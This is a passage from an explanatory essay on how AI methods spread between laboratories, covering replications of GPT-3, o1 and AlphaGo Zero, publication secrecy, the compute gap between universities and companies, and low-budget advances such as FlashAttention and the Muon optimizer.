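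Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not appreciated how useful such a model would be. Google gave the idea less attention than DeepMind did and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, though it had at least as much computing power. This is the best evidence for the first channel in any of these cases, although the ranking is his judgement and not a measurement.

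Code mattered much less to the strongest groups. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published its training code beforehand, Meta would have finished its model two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective training a smaller model, would have finished about two months sooner.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it announced in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, and published a chart in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how the training worked, and users could see only a summary of the reasoning.

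DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, four months later, with weights and a paper. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek's method has the model write a group of answers to each problem, and a program checks whether each is correct. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the training signal is:

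$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets a signal of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answer more likely and that of the others less likely. Nobody has to write a good chain of reasoning for the model to imitate.

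The news probably spread more slowly than the four months imply. DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented a similar model on the same day as R1, which also suggests that several groups were already close to building one.

Anyone who can use a system can also train another on its answers. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek replied that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it trained on contained text from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much training on such text helped DeepSeek.

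Small groups copied DeepSeek's method within days of its publication. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues showed the same kind of learning in a number puzzle for less than $30. In February another Berkeley group spent about $4,500 to further train a small model that DeepSeek had released, and raised its score on the same competition from 28.8% to 43.1%. Neither group reproduced R1 as a whole, since the first result covers only a simple puzzle and the second depended on DeepSeek's weights.

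### Delay and disclosure

| Demonstration | What its makers disclosed at first | Replication | Delay | Cost of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Paper | Leela Zero | One week to start, about six months to become the strongest open program | Volunteers' computers |
| AlphaGo Zero | Paper | ELF OpenGo | Six months | 74 GPU-years for the final model |
| AlphaGo Zero | Paper, followed by other groups' open code | KataGo | 16 months to a first version | 1.4 GPU-years |
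| AlphaFold 2 (December 2020) | Conference talk | RoseTTAFold | Six months, slightly less accurate | No comparable figure |
| AlphaFold 2 (July 2021) | Paper, weights, code for running it | OpenFold | About a year | 44 A100 chips |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Paper, pseudocode, limited web access | Chai-1 and Boltz-1 | Four and six months | For Boltz-1, about a quarter of the original computing time |
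| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Paper, paid access | OPT-175B | 23 months | About $6 million |
| o1 (September 2024) | Results, paid access | DeepSeek-R1 | Four months | $294,000, on top of an existing model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Paper, weights | Small Berkeley projects | Days to weeks | $30 to $4,500 |

More disclosure did not reliably shorten the delay. GPT-3 came with a detailed paper and took the longest to copy, while o1 came with almost no description of its method and took four months. The replicating group's resources and motives seem to have mattered more. OpenFold took longer than RoseTTAFold despite having much more information to work from, but it was meant to be an exact copy, and scientists could already use the original.

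How much a team disclosed seems to have affected who could build on its work. Only organisations with a great deal of computing power or hundreds of volunteers could rebuild AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3 from a paper. When other teams released code or weights, people with a few GPUs could do so too. Nine cases are too few to establish this, especially since famous replications are easier to find than abandoned attempts.

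### What became of MuZero?

DeepMind published MuZero with pseudocode but no working program. Werner Duvaud released an open reimplementation, MuZero General, in 2019, within six weeks of the preprint. *MiniZero* (2023), an academic comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero, cites MuZero General and tests both methods on Othello, Atari games and Go. Its Go experiments used a 9×9 board, which suggests that the full game was still expensive for universities.

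The clearest measured improvement came from EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye, Yang Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Berkeley published in 2021. They kept MuZero's three functions and its search, but aimed for a system that could learn an Atari game from two hours of play. Their main addition was a penalty for mispredicting the next hidden state. EfficientZero's median score over 26 games was 109% of the human score, compared with about 23% for MuZero after the same amount of play. Removing the penalty lowered the mean score from 194% to 88%, so much of the gain came from fixing a weakness in MuZero's model.

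DeepMind, which developed MuZero, also extended it. Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance such as backgammon. Sampled MuZero handles very large numbers of possible actions by considering only a sample. A third version produced the 4% bitrate saving at YouTube.

People often list AlphaTensor and AlphaDev among MuZero's successes too, but both descend mainly from AlphaZero. AlphaTensor, from 2022, looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. One can write the whole task as a three-dimensional array $T$, and a method that uses $R$ multiplications is a way of splitting it into $R$ simple pieces:

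$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Each piece is built from three lists of numbers, $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$. AlphaTensor treats this as a one-player game. It starts with $T$, subtracts one piece per move, and tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. A program can calculate the effect of each subtraction exactly, so a learned model would only introduce errors. AlphaTensor did adopt Sampled MuZero's method of sampling actions, because the number of possible pieces is enormous.

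Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and took 49 by the best method known before AlphaTensor. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind also used it to find methods that run fast on particular chips, and reported that these multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than common methods. Within a week of publication, two mathematicians in Austria improved one of the published methods, for 5×5 matrices, from 96 multiplications to 95. They didn't need DeepMind's code because the method was written out in full.

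AlphaDev (2023) used a similar search to build short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. It shortened the program for sorting three items from 18 instructions to 17, and the one for five items from 46 to 42. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the results. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

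MuZero's search has spread much less in language models. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and listed it among its failed attempts. A language model can choose among many thousands of word fragments at every step, compared with a few dozen legal moves in a chess position. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also had trouble training a network to judge half-finished reasoning, which the search relies on. Moonshot also reported good results without tree search.

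DeepMind's AlphaProof is the main exception. It searches for mathematical proofs with a method based on AlphaZero, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it too has exact rules and doesn't need MuZero's learned model. The leading companies may use tree search in ways they haven't described. The main practice that the published methods keep from the game programs is training a system on its own successful attempts.

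### People who change employer

Some of MuZero's researchers now work for other companies. Julian Schrittwieser moved to Anthropic, and Ioannis Antonoglou co-founded the start-up Reflection AI. Outsiders cannot trace what knowledge they took with them, because neither company publishes its training methods in full.

Anthropic is the best-known case of staff taking what they knew to a new company. The former OpenAI employees who founded it in 2021 included several people who had co-written the GPT-3 paper. By mid-2023 it had carried out a training run that, by Cottier and colleagues' estimates, would be the third-largest on record. Investors' money was also essential, so the speed of Anthropic's rise isn't a measure of what its staff knew.

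Companies evidently think people carry valuable knowledge. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had some staff in Britain sign agreements not to work for a competitor for up to a year after leaving. California, where most of its rivals are based, doesn't enforce such agreements.

### From staged release to sealed methods

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own version of the full model in August, trained at an estimated cost of $50,000, so OpenAI had delayed wide access by about six months. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which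 could mean that the caution was unnecessary or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

OpenAI presented GPT-2's staged release as an experiment in responsible publication. Later restrictions have had more to do with competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former DeepMind researchers, reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, so the policy affected the most valuable work more than the total number of papers.

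Finished systems show the same trend. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code, and only 4 had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Many developers now release weights but not training code, so outsiders can run and modify a model but can't repeat its training.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, which anyone can check without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can build on the verified results immediately, much as the two in Austria did with AlphaTensor's, but a rival laboratory learns little more than that such a model is possible.

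### Should a laboratory publish?

The usual scientific case for publishing is that others can check the work and improve it, as ELF OpenGo and KataGo did for AlphaZero. Tanksley and Wunsch add that the public has a claim on results it has paid for, which is a strong argument for university work but doesn't apply to DeepMind. Outside researchers also need access to study a system's faults, as the work on AlphaFold's memory shows.

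Those who favor withholding research want partly to prevent misuse and partly to avoid speeding up AI. Rethink Priorities argues that laboratories should examine more carefully whether they are in a race to publish, since the harm from speeding up AI may outweigh the benefit of publishing first. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another group would have taken six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% interval of 1–18 months. He also estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays slowed others significantly but did not calculate by how much.

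If publicity is as important as Cottier believes, a laboratory that announces a result but keeps the method secret loses much of the benefit of secrecy. For example, every competitor learned from the o1 announcement that long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was worth the money, while outside researchers did not get the details they would need to check or study it. This approach makes commercial sense, because customers have to know about a product, but it looks weak as a safety measure, at least when several well-funded competitors are close behind.

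Secrecy works better against groups with little money. They can't search for a missing method by trial and error at full scale, so withholding the weights may keep them from getting a capable model for years. That protects against some kinds of misuse, but it also keeps the model from most universities.

### Measuring the speed of diffusion

Epoch AI measures how far models with open weights lag behind the best models overall. If a closed model first reached a certain score in January and an open one reached it in July, the lag is six months. In late 2024, Epoch put the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average at about three months. In January 2026, it reported that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the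 two comparisons overlap a good deal.

These estimates use different tests and periods, so the fall from a year to three months is partly due to a change of method. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which makes the lag look shorter than users would find it. Comparisons of public models also miss unreleased ones, such as Gopher, which DeepMind had for about a year before telling anyone.

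A short lag also doesn't show that knowledge has spread. An open model may catch up because its makers read a paper, hired someone, trained on a rival model's answers or had the same idea independently.

Patents allow a more direct measurement because each one lists earlier patents it builds on. Stanford HAI reports that most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years of publication. After ten years, 19% of American patents have no citations, compared with 32% of Japanese and 44% of Chinese patents. American patents receive 52% of all citations to AI patents, although the United States received about 12% of the AI patents granted in 2024.

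Part of this difference arises because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and citation rules vary. Stanford HAI also notes that researchers dispute whether citations measure influence at all. Patents are a particularly slow guide in AI because offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, and by the time a typical patent gets its first citation, the method may be several generations old. Patent records would not show, for example, that MuZero General existed before DeepMind filed its patent application for MuZero.

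## Can groups without commercial budgets still advance the strongest systems?

A university group can read about a new method within days of its publication, but it often can't afford to test the method at full size. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. University laboratories made around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

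The gap is smaller in ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams had. This compares the hardware's top speed and leaves out how long each team used it, so it may understate the difference. The gap comes from staffing as well as money, because running thousands of chips together takes specialists, and doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams.

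A group with little computing power can still find something that improves the strongest systems. It can also match those systems for less money, or build on top of them, but neither advances the frontier by itself.

### Gains that grow with scale

The case against small groups is that the most important improvements favour whoever has the most computing power. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured how much computation each of several improvements saves. A method's gain is 2 if it halves the computation needed to train a network to the same performance. A method is scale-invariant if its gain is the same in small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if its gain is, say, 2 in a small run and 200 in a large one.

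The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes gave gains well under 2x. For example, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and the choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four newer components predicted 3.55x, but together they gave only 1.33x.

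They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They trained both at many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in predicting text and $C$ is the training compute. The number 1.9 is the researchers' estimate of the loss that even a perfect network would have on this text. For the transformer, $A$ is 86.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.093. For the LSTM, $A$ is 39.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.067. Solving for $C$ gives the computation that each network needs to reach a given loss:

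| Loss | Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| 3.4 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 207 |

Gundlach and colleagues give 7.9 and 29 for the first two rows. Their figures probably differ from those in the table because the published exponents are rounded. The last row is far beyond the sizes they trained.

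The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide extra computation between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of it into a larger network. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The difference hardly matters in small training runs but grows in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from DeepMind's formula, assuming that developers had followed the two recommendations.

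At 2023 computing budgets, the estimated gains in training efficiency are 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla change and 2.6-fold from all the other changes counted. Together they make training about 3,360 times as efficient. Google and DeepMind produced the two largest gains, and a group that trains only small networks gets a small part of either.

The research organisation Forethought suspects that scale matters even more than this. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Gundlach and colleagues count these as a constant twofold gain, but the paper cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, rising with computation. It also notes that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test, so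 a group without large machines could discard a method as important as the transformer.

The estimate of 3,360 is very uncertain because it extrapolates from networks with at most 29 million parameters to ones thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since few people have studied how to scale it.

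The study didn't test improvements in training data, which may have been worth more than the changes to the networks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The 2025 recipe came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may come from data quality, and that much of it may come from a few scale-dependent changes.

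Even if the estimates are right, they show who benefits most from an idea, which may not be the same as who can come up with it. A university could have afforded the first transformer experiments, and the transformer clearly beat the LSTM even at the smallest scale in the MIT study. The Chinchilla study is a better example of research that only a company could do, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models for it, some with 16 billion parameters.

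### FlashAttention

Counting operations also misses FlashAttention, one of the most useful improvements to come from a university. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues published it in May 2022. It speeds up attention by moving less data between a graphics chip's main memory and the smaller, faster memory beside its processors. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the main memory held 40 gigabytes and the fast memory about 20 megabytes in total, but the fast memory could deliver data more than ten times as quickly.

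Attention calculates a score for each word in a text against every other word. For a text of 8,192 words, this produces a table of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 megabytes at two bytes per score, and a network makes many such tables in every layer. The usual program wrote each table to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, then wrote the weights to memory and read them back to calculate the averages, which left the processors idle much of the time.

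FlashAttention works through the text in blocks that fit in the fast memory. The difficulty is that each weight depends on the sum over all the scores, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It therefore keeps two running totals and divides one by the other at the end:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + e^{s_j}, \qquad o \leftarrow o + e^{s_j} h_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of word $j$ and $h_j$ is the network's description of it. Take two words with scores of 2 and 1. The first adds 7.39 to $\ell$ and the second adds 2.72, so $\ell$ ends at 10.11 and $o$ at $7.39h_1 + 2.72h_2$. Dividing gives $0.73h_1 + 0.27h_2$, exactly what ordinary attention gives, and the program never had to store the table. (The real program also rescales the totals as it goes, to keep the numbers from growing too large.)

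During training, FlashAttention recalculates scores when it needs them again because that is quicker than fetching them from memory. In the Stanford group's test on a medium-sized GPT-2, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Attention ran almost six times as fast, yet this would count as a slight loss by the measure that Gundlach and colleagues at MIT use. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out such advances. Patel and Han argue that this kind of work mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible.

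FlashAttention advanced the strongest systems, since it is one of the methods Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Companies have since helped keep it fast on new hardware. The second version reached only about 35% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. A third version, published in 2024 with authors from Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Together AI, reached up to 75%.

### An optimizer from a public contest

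Of these cases, Muon had the smallest budget. It is an optimizer, a rule for changing a network's parameters after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan and other participants developed it in 2024 in a contest that Jordan started. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 45-minute run would cost $12 and the faster one about 60 cents.

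Muon accounts for a modest part of that gain. According to its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, it improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The other gains came from dozens of changes by many people. The contest is a strict test because a new optimizer has to beat a program that others have already tuned. Jordan distrusts published claims about new optimizers, saying "I only trust speedruns," and never wrote a formal paper on Muon.

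Most of a network's parameters form matrices, and the calculated change to each one is a matrix too. That change is usually much larger in some directions than in others. If the sizes in two directions are 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update mostly alters the first. Muon makes the sizes roughly equal by putting each size $s$ through the same formula five times:

$$s \leftarrow 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

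A size of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then varies between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. The resulting sizes are close enough to equal for training, and the procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. Muon simplifies Shampoo, a method that Google researchers published in 2018, so it comes partly from commercial research.

Moonshot adapted Muon for large models. In its review of earlier work, *MuonAll* (2025) describes two of the changes: shrinking the parameters slightly at each step and adjusting the size of the updates for each group of parameters. Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest's model. For that run, it also had to stop attention scores from growing out of control. Srivastava says that GLM 4.5, another large Chinese model, was also trained with Muon.

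Other developers also adopted Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek used it for most parts of the model because it made training converge faster and more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that treats each part of the attention mechanism separately, and reports that the makers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found it useful. PyTorch now includes both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions of Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough for outsiders to know whether their strongest models use Muon.

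Researchers disagree about how much computation Muon saves. Moonshot found it about twice as efficient as AdamW, the standard optimizer, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) similarly reports that Muon reaches any given loss with 48–52% of the computation AdamW needs. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) recommends Muon as a direct replacement for AdamW in industrial training.

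Muon's results are less impressive when it is compared with a carefully tuned AdamW. Weights & Biases' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that Muon and similar methods speed up training by 30–40%, measured in steps. In the full paper on those experiments, the speedup fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for one with 1.2 billion parameters. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon always did better when both optimizers saw the same amount of data, but that AdamW did better on language models when they were compared by training time. The version of Muon tested spent over half the training time on its own calculations. That share should be much smaller in a large run, where the model processes far more text between updates.

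Muon is still the best evidence that an experiment costing a few dollars can improve very large systems. It also suggests that small groups are well placed to find improvements that help about equally at every scale, because a cheap test can reveal them. The MIT experiments suggest that the choice of optimizer is one such improvement. A university can't easily check whether the gain holds at full size, but in this case Moonshot did.

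### Reasoning for a few dollars

The cheap reasoning experiments of early 2025 had less effect on the strongest systems. TinyZero, the Berkeley project that cost less than $30, used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 19, 36, 55 and 7 can make 65 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). The program rewarded a small language model for correct answers, and the model learned to try a combination, check it and try another. A model with 500 million parameters only learned to guess, while models with at least 1.5 billion learned to search. So this method too seems to need a certain scale, though a modest one.

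The s1 project, by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, Ai2 and the start-up Contextual AI, did not use reinforcement learning. The team collected about 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba to imitate that reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

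They also found a simple way to make the model think longer. Whenever the model produced an ending, the program replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. On the 2024 mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to test R1, this raised the model's score from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers out of 30 questions. The new score was higher than the 45% of OpenAI's o1-preview but well below R1's.

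s1 and TinyZero matched, at very low cost, part of what companies had already shown. Both depended on Alibaba's models, which had cost millions of dollars to train, and s1 also depended on Google's. Later work by the University of Washington and Ai2 suggests how large that dependence can be. The researchers trained another Alibaba model on mathematics with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Still, s1 and TinyZero contributed evidence, open to anyone with a few chips, about what makes this kind of training work.

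### OLMo 3

Ai2 trains its own models from scratch, which makes it much less dependent on companies. In November 2025 it released OLMo 3, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It published the training data, the code and intermediate copies of the models along with the final weights, so others can check what a model was trained on and when it learned something.

Ai2 reported that the larger reasoning version of OLMo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. The work took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. OLMo 3 did not match the strongest models of the time, and Ai2 did not claim it did.

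Even this project relied on companies' models after the first stage of training. To teach OLMo 3 to reason, Ai2 trained it on text written by models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. For preference training, Ai2 paired answers from a strong Alibaba model with answers from a weak one. OLMo 3 is valuable mainly because researchers can repeat and alter every step of its training, which few companies offer.

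### One researcher and three companies' models

In February 2026 an independent researcher, Johan Land, held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, a test on which companies compete. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in two guesses. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports a score of 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the next best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

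Land's program makes up to 29 attempts at a puzzle. In some attempts it presents the puzzle as text, in some it presents it as a slightly distorted picture, and in others it asks for code that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Google's Gemini 3 makes 7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes 1. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts together and choose the two most likely answers.

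The variety of attempts seems to have mattered more than the judging. In Land's own run on 167 public test grids, at least one attempt was right for 144 grids, and the program solved 128. By his figures, choosing the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges added 8, including one grid that no attempt had got right. In another case, 20 attempts had settled on two wrong answers, and the judges picked the only correct answer.

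GPT-5.2 on its own scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. In the official run, Land's program scored 20 percentage points higher at $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times the price. The program demonstrated that existing models could do more than their makers had shown, and a full run on the public puzzles cost only about $2,400.

But the program depended entirely on the companies. In the public run, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. For the official run, the privacy setting on OpenAI's service disabled the tools that let a model test its own programs, so Land had to use a weaker method for those attempts. Within days of the announcement, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Google can hardly have learned from Land's result that quickly. Land expects the advantage of such combinations to shrink as single models improve.

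### What public computers can do

Governments have built large machines for research, but many projects share them. In 2023, a US task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. The pilot, which began in January 2024, has relied on existing government machines and contributions from companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER in Germany, inaugurated that September, has about 24,000.

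Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If a chip in one of these public machines does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, all of JUPITER would need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{24{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 20 months with nothing else running. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years. A comparison with the models of late 2026 would probably be worse for the public machines.

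The largest fully public effort so far is probably Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained its 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion word fragments, using up to 4,096 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, the training took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. Apertus was among the best fully open models but well behind the leading commercial ones.

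Public computers are much more useful for research like FlashAttention or Muon. JUPITER could run the contest's original 45-minute program almost 100,000 times in a day. A group's share of the machine, or a shortage of people with good ideas to test, is more likely to hold back that kind of work.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could relieve the shortage of people. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, had two AI agents work on a version of the speed contest in which entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Both agents beat the best human entry of 2,990 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus reached 2,930.

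That 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, which alone would cost $28,000 at $2 per hour. The company found the agents very good at searching for settings and combining known methods. Agents may also be well suited to improving training data. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past gains of that kind came from experiments an automated researcher could simply try.

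Whether agents narrow the gap depends on whether each group is limited by people or by computing. Suppose a person can run 50 experiments a year. A university group has 4 people but can afford the computing for only 100 experiments. A company has 400 people and can afford the computing for 100,000. Without agents, the university runs 100 experiments and the company runs 20,000, because the company doesn't have enough people to use all the computing it can afford. If agents let each person run five times as many, the university still runs 100, but the company now runs 100,000. The company goes from running 200 times as many experiments as the university to running 1,000 times as many.

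A group with more computing power than people would gain from AI tools that do some of the research work. Land built his program alone over several months, with AI tools helping to design it and write the code. A few years earlier, he would probably have needed a team. But most university groups are already shorter of computing power than of people. Companies also own the best agents and can use new ones before anyone else can.
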